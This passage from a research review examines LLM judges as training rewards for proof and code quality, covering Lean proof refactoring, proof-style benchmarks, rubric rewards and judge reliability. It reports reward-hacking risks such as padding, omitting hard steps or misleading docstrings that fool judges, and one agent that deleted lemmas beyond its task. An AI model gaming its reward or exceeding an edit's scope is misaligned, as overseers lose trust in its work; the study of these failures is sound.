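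GRPO depends more on ranking attempts at the same theorem than on deciding whether one is ready to merge, so Caldwell's test is closer to what training needs. But a judge that approves almost everything would be poor at deciding what to merge, and even with a better ranking, the top attempt might not be one that maintainers want. *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026), an expert review of a partly automated formalisation, separates complaints that an automated loop can fix from those that persist because they require judgment about future reuse.

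### Rebuilding proofs around reusable lemmas

Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-Refactor*, concentrate on the splitting that Caldwell's test mostly excludes. They started with 108 model-written Lean proofs of problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. Their system uses Claude Code, a coding agent, to restructure each proof in four phases:

1. It copies promising passages out of the proof and turns each into a separate temporary theorem.
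2. It groups similar passages and designs more general helper lemmas to replace them.
3. It proves the temporary theorems and the new lemmas.
4. It rewrites the original proof to use the new lemmas and deletes the temporary theorems.

Each phase starts in a new session and receives only the Lean file from the previous phase. Claude Opus 4.6 edits the file, and Gemini 3.1 Pro suggests which passages to extract and how to generalise them.

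One problem asks for a proof that, given any sequence of compact sets of rational numbers, some compact set of rationals is not contained in any set in the sequence. The original proof chooses a point near 0 outside each of these sets, then uses dozens of lines to show that the chosen points, together with 0, form a compact set. A standard refactoring tool moved that argument into a helper lemma, but the lemma still applied only to this problem, and the code shrank from 86 lines to 84.

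Proof-Refactor found the general fact that a sequence converges to a given point if its nth term lies within 1/(n + 1) of that point for every n. Mathlib already had a theorem that a convergent sequence and its limit form a compact set, so the long argument was no longer necessary. The new version has 52 lines, and its helper lemma applies in any space with a suitable notion of distance.

A judge scored the results on 15 items in five groups, from 1 to 5, and could search Mathlib while doing so. The average scores on the main set of 96 proofs were:

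| Group | What the judge looks for | Standard tool | Proof-Refactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | The main theorem reads like an outline | 3.80 | 4.21 |
| Signature quality | Helper lemmas have natural, general statements | 3.46 | 4.14 |
| Tactic quality | Automation doesn't hide the main idea | 3.97 | 4.19 |
| Reuse | Helper lemmas are useful, and none goes unused | 3.84 | 4.24 |
| Human readability | The proof is clear, follows Mathlib style and is easy to maintain | 3.67 | 4.18 |

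The standard tool also ran on Claude Opus 4.6. On the other 12 proofs, the average score over all the items was 4.27 with Proof-Refactor and 3.96 with the standard tool.

Under the rubric, the judge should not reward short code or a large number of lemmas, and should penalise wrappers, unused helpers and helpers that merely hide a huge proof. A definition like `a` in the Ramaekers disproof should therefore lose points. The judge seems to have followed the instruction about length at least partly, since on the smaller set Proof-Refactor scored higher than the standard tool despite removing fewer words (4.5% against 8.3%).

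These gains are less certain than they appear in the table. The largest is in the generality and naturalness of lemma statements, which Proof-Refactor has a dedicated phase for improving, so the rubric rewards something the system was designed to do. Fu and colleagues also reviewed 28 problems by hand with the same rubric, and they preferred the same version as the judge in 75% of cases. Because the sample is so small, the 95% interval is about 57% to 87%.

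In a follow-up experiment on a subset of the problems, the full system had an average gain of 0.31 points but won on only 39.1% of the problems and lost on 52.2%. This is possible if its wins were larger than its losses, but it means the typical proof may not have improved. The paper describes these figures as comparisons with the original proofs, yet the gains it lists for each group match those over the standard tool, so it is unclear which of the two the system was losing to. Without Gemini's help, the system had an average loss of 0.55 points.

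### Checking an edit against its instructions

Judges do better when the question is more specific. *APE-Bench* (Xin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to make changes to Mathlib, such as automating one proof about square roots and adding three related lemmas. Once an edit compiles, three copies of GPT-5.2 judge it and the majority decides. The judges consider whether the edit does the mathematics the task intended, meets every requirement, and avoids unnecessary changes.

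None of these questions is directly about readability. A tangled proof could pass all three, although the question about unnecessary changes does bear on maintenance. Experts rated 64 edits for comparison:

| Question | Judges' accuracy | Wrongly rejected | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the mathematics right? | 92.2% | 5 | 0 |
| Does it meet the requirements? | 93.8% | 4 | 0 |
| Does it avoid unnecessary changes? | 89.1% | 3 | 4 |
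| Overall verdict | 90.6% | 2 | 4 |

The judges were least accurate on the question closest to maintainability, the only one of the three questions on which they accepted work that the experts had rejected. In one case, an agent asked to add a single declaration did so correctly but also deleted 15 existing lemmas, rewrote eight proofs and renamed six lemmas. The expert rejected the edit, but all three judges accepted it and said the refactoring improved clarity.

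The judges could also be too strict. In another case, an agent proved the required theorem and made a few small changes that the expert thought helped readability. Two of the three judges rejected the edit for going beyond the task. Xin and colleagues suggest giving judges explicit measures of scope, such as limits on the size of an edit and warnings about deletions, both of which a program could check. If such a judge supplied a training reward, those checks would help stop a policy from being rewarded for destructive edits that it presents as tidying up.

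### No prover trained on a judge's sense of style

Caldwell proposes using ProofJudge's scores as a reward in reinforcement learning. As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a Lean prover on a judge's score for style. It is therefore an open question whether such training would produce proofs that Mathlib's reviewers prefer.

Researchers have tried rewards that a program can calculate. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) describes a seven-billion-parameter model trained to simplify proofs with a reward based on correctness and length. Fu and colleagues point out that rewarding brevity can favor compressing a proof over finding meaningful helper lemmas. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) reports no obvious improvement from a five-part reward. One part counted the steps in a proof, on the theory that fewer steps often mean a more elegant argument, and another gave credit for powerful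 tactics.

More detailed feedback from Lean also doesn't distinguish good proofs from ones that merely compile. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) adds rewards for individual tactics to the usual reward for a complete proof, but these rewards still depend on validity. According to *Lean Refactor* (2026), provers that learn from correctness alone often write long, hard-to-read proofs because their reward doesn't penalize redundant steps. The paper uses an agent to rewrite the finished proofs with the help of a database of refactoring strategies.

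Rewarding short proofs and powerful tactics could make proofs harder to read. A policy could replace ten clear steps with one call to `grind`, a tactic that searches for a proof automatically. The proof would still be valid, but a reader would no longer see how the argument works.

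## Can a judge score how clear and illuminating a written proof is?

Most mathematicians write proofs in prose mixed with formulas, which the Lean kernel can't check. A judge therefore has to decide whether the proof is correct before its assessment of the writing is very useful. Nearly all the evidence on how well judges assess the writing comes from scoring proofs that models had already produced. The closest training experiment rewarded sound reasoning, but a proof can be sound and still be unclear.

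### Why graders set style aside

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProofBench, a set of 435 model-written solutions to 145 competition problems. Experts scored each solution from 0 to 7, using a marking scheme that lists the steps that earn points. One problem asks for a proof that a certain kind of polynomial has a non-real root. A solution earns one point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, two for a counting argument, two for showing that two neighbouring coefficients are both zero, and two for proving that this can't happen when the roots are all real and different. Those steps account for all seven points, so a proof that contains them gets full marks however clumsily it is written.

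Even correctness is hard to judge. When DeepSeek-R1 scored these solutions with neither a marking scheme nor a reference solution, its marks were about 2.6 points too high on average. A marking scheme reduced the excess to 0.4. Marks from OpenAI's o3 were 0.9 points too high with neither document, and almost exactly right on average with both. These judges date from 2025, but the size of their errors explains why researchers worked on correctness first.

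A polished style can also mislead a grader, so MathArena, a platform that tests models on mathematics, removes the style before grading. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes how Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote every solution to the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad in the same concise, formal language before three other language-model calls marked it. Gemini was told not to change any mathematical claim or repair any error. The marking schemes could not require particular variable names unless the logic depended on them. The judges never see the original wording, so they can't give credit for good exposition.

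Human graders give some weight to clarity. In its instructions to models entering the 2025 Putnam competition, MathArena told them that human judges would assess accuracy, thoroughness and clarity, and would assume that a writer who didn't explain a step couldn't explain it. Under that rule, a clear explanation protects a proof from losing marks, but the instructions don't offer extra marks for a proof that teaches the reader something.

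### Comparing correct proofs

Petrov and colleagues built the ProofRank benchmark to measure what these graders leave out. Models must write full solutions to 382 high-school competition problems with known final answers. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, checks whether the answer is correct and whether every step follows from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact. ProofRank compares two models only on problems that both solved.

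Judging only correct solutions matters because models that fail to solve a problem often write something elegant and wrong. When Petrov and colleagues included incorrect solutions, the rating for avoiding heavy computation rose by 326 points for Step 3.5 Flash, which solves 34% of the problems, and fell by 376 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which solves 93%. Unless proofs must also be correct, a reward for elegance could favor models that leave out the difficult part.

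The benchmark has five measures:

| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Conciseness | How little text a model could cut without changing the argument |
| Computational ease | How well the proof avoids long calculations and case checks |
| Cognitive simplicity | How easy the techniques and connections are to follow |
| Diversity | How varied a model's approaches are over four attempts |
| Adaptivity | Whether a model can write a correct proof using a requested technique |

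To measure conciseness, a model shortens the proof as far as it can while preserving the logic. The compressibility of a proof p is

C(p) = |p| / |p̃|,

where |p| is the number of English words in the original and |p̃| the number in the shortened version. A 600-word proof that compresses to 200 words has a compressibility of 3, so the compressing model considered two thirds of its words unnecessary. A 900-word proof that compresses only to 750 has a compressibility of 1.2, and therefore counts as more concise even though it is longer. Two proofs tie if their values differ by no more than 10% of the larger one.

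To assess computational ease and cognitive simplicity, the judge reads two correct solutions to the same problem and picks the better one on each quality. A proof can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, placing a geometry problem on coordinate axes may remove the need for a clever idea but require a page of routine algebra.

Diversity and adaptivity describe models instead of single proofs. The judge summarises the techniques in each correct solution and groups similar ones. If Pⱼ is the share of a model's correct solutions in group j, its diversity on that problem is the entropy

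H = −Σ Pⱼ log Pⱼ.

Four correct solutions score 0 if they all use the same technique, 0.56 if three share a technique and one differs, and 1.39 if all four use different techniques. To measure adaptivity, Petrov and colleagues took 445 techniques from human solutions and asked models to use them. An attempt succeeds only if the proof is correct and uses the technique in a substantial way.

### Do people agree with the scores?

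Three of the researchers and one outside annotator with International Mathematical Olympiad-level experience compared pairs of solutions. They also judged elegance and insightfulness, meaning whether a solution introduces ideas that transfer to other problems. Agreement between annotators counts as 100% if they had the same preference, 50% if only one of them saw a difference, and 0% if they had opposite preferences.

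| Quality | Agreement between annotators | Automatic measure's agreement with annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | 58.2% | 59.9% |
| Computational ease | 84.8% | 82.1% |
| Cognitive simplicity | 80.7% | 85.3% |
| Insightfulness | 85.1% | Not automated |
| Elegance | 83.0% | Not automated |

The judge agreed with the annotators on computational ease and cognitive simplicity about as well as they agreed with one another. Annotators reached opposite verdicts on conciseness because solutions were wordy in different ways and they noticed different redundant passages. The compression formula's low agreement with them is therefore weak evidence against it. Choosing the solution with fewer words matched the annotators only 42.3% of the time, which suggests that a plain length penalty would be a poor way to reward concise proofs.

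Petrov and colleagues first had the judge score each solution from 0 to 10 against a rubric. The judge agreed with the annotators only about 66% of the time on both computational ease and cognitive simplicity. One rubric graded a proof by the background its hardest idea required, from middle school to advanced research, but judges couldn't reliably identify that background. The researchers had similar trouble rating proofs themselves from 0 to 5. This complicates training, since rubric rewards usually rely on scores for individual solutions.

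The study is small, with 112 human comparisons for each quality and only 22 from the outside annotator. All participants were mathematically experienced. Their agreement shows that a judge can predict which of two proofs such readers find simpler, but it is weak evidence of which proof students would find simpler.

### Concise, simple and correct are different things

A statistical model converts the comparisons into ratings. Apart from a correction for position bias, the probability that model a beats model b is

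1 / (1 + e^(−(rₐ − r_b)/400)),

where rₐ and r_b are their ratings. A lead of 242 points, the full range of the 13 main models on cognitive simplicity, therefore means winning about 65% of comparisons. A lead of 1,800, roughly the range on conciseness, means winning about 99%. Some of the results were:

| Model | Problems solved | Average compressibility | Computational ease | Cognitive simplicity |
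|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.4% | 1.46 | 1609 | 1256 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 1.93 | 1566 | 1338 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.0% | 1.43 | 1636 | 1306 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.7% | 3.51 | 1027 | 1169 |
| GLM-5 | 49.1% | 2.78 | 829 | 1182 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 29.3% | 2.64 | 1414 | 1215 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions were on average 3.5 times longer than necessary. The model often restates the goal, defines each step in great detail and repeats the result before giving the final answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved somewhat more of the problems and padded its solutions far less.

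Qwen3.5-397B solved the fewest problems of the 13 models but ranked fourth on computational ease. Petrov and colleagues read its solutions and found that it tended to look for more elegant ideas, particularly in geometry, where most of the other models relied on brute-force calculation.

Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and each of the first four measures was only between 0.2 and 0.4. Adaptivity reached 0.89, as expected, because an incorrect proof can't succeed on it. With so few models, these correlations are imprecise, and the three most accurate models took first place on four of the five measures. But models of similar accuracy differ enough on these measures to show that accuracy alone doesn't determine how a proof reads.

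### Asking for a better style can cost correctness

Petrov and colleagues tested whether models write clearer proofs when asked to. They gave 11 models extra instructions and compared the resulting solutions with the models' usual ones. The table shows the changes in rating and in the share of problems solved (in percentage points).

| Instruction | Median change in rating | Median change in accuracy | Largest fall in accuracy |
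|---|---|---|---|
| Make the proof easier to follow | +66 | −1.8 | −14.7 |
| Use less computation | +250 | −2.3 | −13.4 |
| Be somewhat shorter | +634 | −5.5 | −15.6 |
| Be much shorter | +1114 | −10.9 | −31.7 |

The instructions worked for nearly every model, but brevity tended to reduce accuracy. Models that tried to write much shorter proofs left out difficult steps or asserted them without proof. Accuracy fell by 31.7 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most accurate model under ordinary instructions, but rose by 5 points for Gemini 3 Flash under the same instruction.

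These experiments varied prompts and did not train any models. However, rewarding a policy for conciseness would push it in the same direction, and a correctness check wouldn't necessarily stop it from omitting steps. Petrov and colleagues examined their checker's decisions on 200 solutions and found 13 errors. In ten of them, the checker had accepted a proof that lacked an important step. If a training run used such a checker to filter out incorrect proofs, some proofs could earn points for brevity because they were incomplete.

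### Which reader should the reward serve?

Petrov and colleagues argue that adaptivity is the only rated quality that everyone should want more of. Experts and novices need different amounts of detail. Heavy computation is tedious to check but less likely to skip a small, necessary detail. A simple proof reaches more readers, but its ideas may be less novel. A model with less diverse approaches gives users more consistent answers. They therefore recommend using the ratings to choose a model for a particular purpose, not to name an overall winner.

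A training reward can't be neutral in this way, because its designer has to decide whether a higher value of each measure raises or lowers the reward, and that decision favors some readers over others. Suppose the reward is 1/C, where C is compressibility. The 600-word proof with a compressibility of 3 gets 0.33, and its 200-word version could get close to 1. The policy would learn to cut the other 400 words, even if a student needed half of them.

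Rewarding high compressibility instead wouldn't help the student either, because a policy could earn the reward by repeating itself. Compressibility counts both a useful intermediate step and a needlessly repeated sentence as removable text, provided the logic survives without them. In the ProofRank tests, Grok 4.1 Fast sometimes duplicated its entire solution even without a reward for doing so. A reward for teaching novices would have to distinguish explanation from padding, which the formula can't do.

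A more promising approach is to name the reader in the task and score whether the proof suits that reader. This gives the reward a definite direction, as requesting a specific technique does for adaptivity. Petrov and colleagues give the example of a sixth-grader, who couldn't be expected to follow a geometry proof that uses complex numbers. A judge can probably detect complex numbers in a proof, but it may not be able to tell which smaller steps would confuse a sixth-grader, especially since judges had trouble assessing background knowledge under the abandoned rubric.

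Petrov and colleagues suggest collecting comparisons separately from school students, undergraduates, teachers and research mathematicians. Without such data, a developer could tell a judge to act as a novice but wouldn't know whether real novices would prefer the same proofs.

### Can a judge recognise an explanation?

ProofRank's measures don't directly capture explanatory value, which is whether a proof shows why its theorem holds. The closest quality in the study is insightfulness, which only people rated. Computational ease correlated with elegance at 0.51, and cognitive simplicity correlated with insightfulness at 0.28. The automatic measures therefore give some information about elegance and insightfulness, but they would be weak substitutes for either.

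One problem from the study illustrates what the annotators valued. The task is to find the most rooks that can stand on a 2025 × 2025 board if no rook attacks four others, where a rook attacks only the nearest rook in each direction. Each interior rook has at least one direction with no other rook, so the border square at the end of that line is empty. This empty square is different for each interior rook, because only the nearest rook on a line has a clear path to the square at its end. There are therefore at least as many empty border squares as interior rooks, so the total number of rooks can't exceed the number of border squares, 8,096. Filling the border with rooks reaches that total.

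Both annotators found this solution more insightful and elegant, but also more verbose, than a rival that defined several overlapping sets of rooks and counted them. If the compression formula also scored this solution as more verbose, a reward for conciseness alone would have favored the rival, which they found less insightful.

In 1978 the philosopher Mark Steiner proposed that an explanatory proof visibly depends on a property that distinguishes something in the theorem from other members of its family. The proof should also show how the result changes when someone substitutes another member.

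The algebraic proof about the calculator keypad does well on this test. Our numbers use base ten, in which each digit counts a power of 10. In another base B, the same algebra shows that every number of this kind is divisible by

(B + 1)(B² + B + 1).

This is 11 × 111 = 1221 for base ten and 9 × 73 = 657 for base eight. The proof that divides each of the sixteen numbers by 37 doesn't reveal this pattern, though it could still rate better on cognitive simplicity.

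A rubric could turn Steiner's idea into a question, such as "What happens to the result in base eight, according to this proof?" A program could check the answer. In base eight, 123321 stands for 42,705, which is 657 × 65. But a capable judge might work out the answer without the proof and credit the proof anyway. A better test would be whether a weaker model answers more accurately with the proof than with the other proof or with none. Someone would still have to choose what to vary. Changing the base is revealing here, but another theorem may belong to several families, and a proof may explain how the result changes in only one of them.

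On Lange's rival account, a proof explains a theorem if it traces the theorem's striking feature to a similar feature of the situation the theorem describes. People find it striking that all sixteen keypad numbers share a divisor. The algebra traces this to something else all sixteen share, digits that climb or fall in equal steps, whereas dividing each number separately makes the common divisor look like a coincidence.

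A judge could name the theorem's striking feature and then look for a matching one in the proof. This may suit a language model better than Steiner's test, because it doesn't require a new calculation. But what is striking depends on the reader, and a routine lemma may have no striking feature, in which case the judge might invent one to fill in the rubric.

The account of explanation behind a rubric would also affect what a policy learns. Lange and James Brown disagree about whether proofs by induction are explanatory, so a rubric based on Lange's view would discourage a method that Brown considers explanatory, even if the judge applied the rubric accurately. Petrov and colleagues found that annotators agreed well about insightfulness without settling what makes a proof explanatory, so a developer could start by testing whether a judge predicts those human comparisons. This would show whether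 the judge's preferences resemble those of experienced readers, but not whether it understands explanation.

### Training for sound reasoning

The closest training experiment addresses a problem that comes before clarity, which is that a model can reach a correct answer through reasoning that doesn't support it. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model has to find every pair of functions that satisfies an equation. The model tries two pairs that fail, then writes down the correct pair without deriving it. It checks the case n = 1 and declares the solution valid for every n.

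Mang and colleagues call such a jump a miracle step. To investigate the cause, they asked the model for its final answer with no reasoning. The correct answer was among its 64 most likely replies for 83% of the problems on which it had made miracle steps, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of faulty reasoning. This suggests that the model sometimes reproduces a memorised answer and attaches an argument to it, though the researchers acknowledge that they found only a correlation with memorisation.

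Rewarding only the final answer encourages a model to reach it without a real derivation as much as with one. Mang and colleagues therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a ten-point rubric for each problem. The example rubric that guided it, for a proof that four given points form a square, assigns one point for stating the goal and strategy, six for verifying the necessary properties, and three for connecting them to the conclusion. The prompt requires each criterion to describe a specific action that a grader can observe, so it bans "clear thinking", "fluent expression", "accuracy" and "rigor" as criteria. A smaller model learned to imitate Gemini's scores under these rubrics and then served as the judge during training.

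The policy was Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model. A comparison run used the same problems and settings but gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The main test used the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition, with 1,024 attempts at each problem. The rubric-trained policy produced at least one solution with a correct answer and sound reasoning on 62.6% of the problems, compared with 26.7% for the policy trained only on final answers. Miracle steps across the four test sets fell from 175 to 50.

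This is good evidence that a rubric can improve the soundness of reasoning, which checking the answer misses, but there are reasons for caution about the size of the improvement. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, and few users would request 1,024 solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores that trained the judge and assessed whether the final solutions were sound. Mang and colleagues compared its assessments with human ones and found no bias towards their policy. They did not train a policy on Gemini's scores without rubrics, so some of the gain may come from using a strong model's scores rather than from the rubrics. Also, 17.6% of the solutions that the trained judge gave full marks reached the answer by faulty reasoning.

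The experiment doesn't show that the proofs became clearer. The policy's solutions grew longer, and errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to more detailed working. They argue that the policy wasn't exploiting the judge by writing longer solutions, because longer solutions were less likely to be correct (correlation −0.24). But harder problems may lead to both longer solutions and more errors, so the correlation doesn't rule out that the judge favors length.

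Some criteria in the example rubric could help readers, such as the point for stating the strategy first. Others would probably make a proof less concise by ProofRank's formula, since the rubric rewards an explicit final statement and Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated poorly partly because it tends to restate its result. In one solution that Mang and colleagues published from the rubric-trained policy, the mathematics starts only after a statement that there is a problem to solve, a promise to break it down, and a list of what the question has already given.

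## How much does a score depend on which judge gives it, and on which run?

A judge that gives the tangled `order_total` 0.7 for readability might give it 0.6 on another run, because language models choose their words partly at random. The score may also change if the developer rewords the prompt, shows the function second instead of first, uses another model as the judge, or writes a new rubric for the same task. Reducing one of these sources of variation may not reduce the others. The most detailed measurements come from judges that scored existing outputs, not from training runs, and they mostly concern correctness or general quality instead of readability.

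### Agreement that chance would produce

The simplest measure of consistency is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two verdicts match. It can be high by chance if nearly every output gets the same verdict. Suppose two judges check 100 functions for clear names:

| | Judge B passes | Judge B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A passes | 90 | 5 |
| Judge A fails | 5 | 0 |

They agree on 90% of the functions. But two judges that each passed 95% of functions at random would agree slightly more often, on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

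κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. These judges have a kappa of about −0.05. If each had passed half the functions and they had still agreed on 90%, kappa would be 0.8.

The difference matters in training because once a policy nearly always meets a criterion, only the few failures distinguish the outputs in a group, and these two judges never mark the same function as failing.

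### Rerunning a judge and changing its prompt

*Bias in the Loop* measures both kinds of variation on 5,352 pairs of answers to programming tasks. One answer in each pair is correct and the other is wrong. The judge first works out its own answer, then picks the better of the two. When the researchers ran each judge twice with the same prompt, it picked the same answer this often:

| Judge | Writing code | Repairing code | Writing tests |
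|---|---|---|---|
| A GPT model | 85.1% | 92.6% | 69.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 83.6% | 91.4% | 70.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 58.6% | 65.8% | 50.4% |

The smallest model's verdicts on tests were no more repeatable than coin tosses, which would match half the time. Caldwell's judges of Lean proofs were also unstable when rerun.

The researchers then left the code alone and added a note to the prompt describing the two answers. One note called the first answer's tone confident and the second's hesitant. Others called the first answer a refined revision, or said that it followed an expert handbook. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-Coder-3B picked the correct program, depending on where it appeared:

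| Note about the first answer | Correct answer shown first | Correct answer shown second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 44.3% |
| Confident tone | 92.6% | 8.4% |
| Refined revision | 86.9% | 16.8% |
| Follows an expert handbook | 78.1% | 23.9% |
| Extended and highly detailed | 30.4% | 72.1% |

Even without a note, this judge favoured the first answer, which is the position bias that Mittal and colleagues had tested for. With the note about tone, it picked the first answer about 92% of the time, whether or not that answer was correct.

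The same note changed the other judges' accuracy less. It raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 67.5% to 76.4% when the correct answer came first and lowered it from 75.4% to 66.9% when the correct answer came second, although this model gave a usable verdict in fewer than half the cases. The GPT model's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 88.9%, but the researchers tested it only with the correct answer first, so the increase shows that the note influenced the model, not that the model judged better.

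All three judges were less likely to choose an answer when a note called it "extended" and called the other answer concise and to the point. This is the opposite of verbosity bias, but only the description changed here, whereas Moon and colleagues had lengthened the actual programs. A judge may still favour longer answers even if it penalises those described as long.

The notes also show why repeatability is a poor way to choose a judge. With the note about tone, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's agreement with itself on writing code rose from 58.6% to 86.1%. But a judge that picked the first answer 92% of the time without reading the code would agree with itself about 85% of the time. Assuming Qwen favoured the first answer equally often in the repeated runs, its chance-corrected agreement (kappa) fell from about 0.15 to about 0.05. On the hardest test-writing tasks, a note crediting the first answer with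 rich formatting and engaging trivia raised the GPT model's consistency from 62% to 73% but lowered its accuracy from 67% to 49%.

### Writing the rubric again

*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* separates variation in the judge's marks from variation in the rubric. In the first experiment, GPT-5.4 marked 400 patches for 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, judging each patch five times with the same rubric. The five runs disagreed on only 4.8% of the individual marks, and 275 patches received the same score every time. Scores near the middle of the range varied most.

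In the second experiment, the agent that writes the rubrics produced three for each task. The same patch's score differed by about 0.11 on average from one rubric to another, and the typical spread was four times as large as when the judge reused one rubric. If we ignore ties, the reported rank correlations imply that about 2% of pairs of patches swapped order when the judge ran again with the same rubric, compared with about 13% when the agent wrote a new one.

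The three sets of rubrics were about equally accurate overall. With each set, a patch that passed the tests outscored one that failed them in 82% to 84% of comparisons. Rubrics can therefore rank particular patches differently without any set being clearly at fault.

A developer who writes one rubric per task and keeps it throughout training won't find this error by rerunning the judge. GRPO compares outputs marked against the same rubric, so a rubric that is equally strict with all of them does no harm. But if the rubric ranks two outputs in the wrong order, it will tend to repeat the mistake each time the task comes up. Averaging over several rubrics should help, though the paper doesn't test this in training. The paper also checks the scores against tests, not readers' opinions. Rubrics for readability might vary more, since a bug report rarely specifies how readable the fix should be.

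A judge's settings can also affect its scores. Setting GPT-5.4's reasoning effort to medium changed the average scores of 107 of the 400 patches by more than 0.10 each. Medium effort also raised the share of marks that varied between runs to 6.9% and used about ten times as many output tokens. The experiment doesn't establish which setting was more accurate.

### Changing the judge

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a toolkit that calculates kappa for each criterion, so that developers can find the unreliable ones. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash marked research reports by three AI systems against 931 yes/no criteria written by experts. The judges agreed on 78.5% of the marks, with a kappa of 0.53. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 54% agreement, so the judges were only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

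They disagreed on about 28% of the criteria that called for critical analysis, but on only 14% to 15% of those about listing items or depth of coverage. A criterion such as "each function does one job" is probably more like the critical-analysis criteria.

Gemini also gave higher scores than Claude did, by 0.15 for OpenAI's reports but only 0.04 for Grok's. GRPO would cancel a uniform difference between judges, but not one that depends on which system wrote the output.

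A second test used 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with reference labels for six criteria, such as factual accuracy and helpfulness. On the 80 conversations used to compare judges, Gemini 3 Flash matched 60% of the labels, GPT-5.4 nano 51% and Llama 3.1 8B 19%. Their average kappas were 0.68, 0.46 and about 0. The choice of judge mattered far more than the precautions Rao and Callison-Burch tried. Removing example verdicts from the prompt or not shuffling the answer options changed a judge's accuracy by less than five percentage points, and sometimes improved it. The researchers ran each configuration only once, and a language model wrote both the conversations and the labels, so small differences mean little.

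One of the six criteria was the length of the reply. In a separate run on all 100 conversations, Gemini identified 70% of the brief replies but only 14% of the verbose ones. A rubric instruction to penalise excessive comments may therefore have little effect if the judge rarely detects them.

### What extra verdicts can fix

Random errors weaken the training signal without changing its average direction. Suppose a readable function deserves 1, an unreadable one deserves 0, and the judge scores each correctly 70% of the time. The readable function then averages 0.7 and the unreadable one 0.3, so the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.4. In a single comparison, the worse function gets the higher reward 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). Over many comparisons, the better function still earns more reward, so the policy can learn, but more slowly.

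Extra verdicts reduce this noise. If five verdicts are independent and each is right 70% of the time, the probability that at least three are right is

0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² ≈ 0.168 + 0.360 + 0.309 = 0.837.

If five judges are each right 70% of the time and make their errors independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time. That falls to 70% if the judges share a bias that makes them all wrong about the same functions.

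Judges on a real panel share some of their errors but not all. Suppose a polished docstring misleads every judge on 20% of the functions, and on the rest each judge is right 87.5% of the time, independently of the others. Each judge is then right 70% of the time overall. A majority of five is right on 98% of the functions without a misleading docstring, or 79% of all functions. Adding judges cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 80%, because they are all wrong on the other 20%.

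The remaining errors are also the most dangerous in training, because the policy can learn to exploit them. A docstring that misleads every judge gets a higher reward each time, whereas random errors don't consistently reward any particular output.

Which extra verdicts help depends on the source of the error. Running one judge five times and averaging its scores reduces random variation but not the judge's biases. A panel of different models can outvote a bias peculiar to one model, but not one that most of them share.

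The one training run in *Autorubric* shows how a result can depend on the judge. Rao and Callison-Burch trained Qwen3-4B to follow complex instructions, with Gemini 3 Flash supplying the reward. The average score Gemini gave on 81 held-out prompts rose by 0.039. When GPT-5.4 mini graded new answers from the original and trained models, the gain was 0.023, small enough to be due to chance. Because both the answers and the judge changed, the comparison can't show how much of the original gain reflected Gemini's preferences.

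### How independent are judges' errors?

Researchers summarise shared error by calculating how many independent judges would provide as much information as the panel. For k judges, the effective number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together. With a correlation of 0.39, five judges are worth about two independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

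Kohli (2026) measured that correlation in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, almost the same as the best single judge (71.8%). A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

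Changing the prompt's wording barely affected the correlation, and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 0.46. Choosing judges from different companies didn't remove the correlation either, since the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families.

Some of these errors may not be real mistakes. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people, many of the items are ambiguous, and the models may have shared a reasonable minority reading. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the nine judges also provided only about as much information as two independent judges on RewardBench, where the reference answers are fixed. Kohli cautions that errors may be more or less correlated in code review.

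More accurate judges aren't necessarily more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on 400 RewardBench pairs:

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 1.4 | 93.3% |
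| Six frontier models and the five open ones | 78% | 3.8 | 91.5% |

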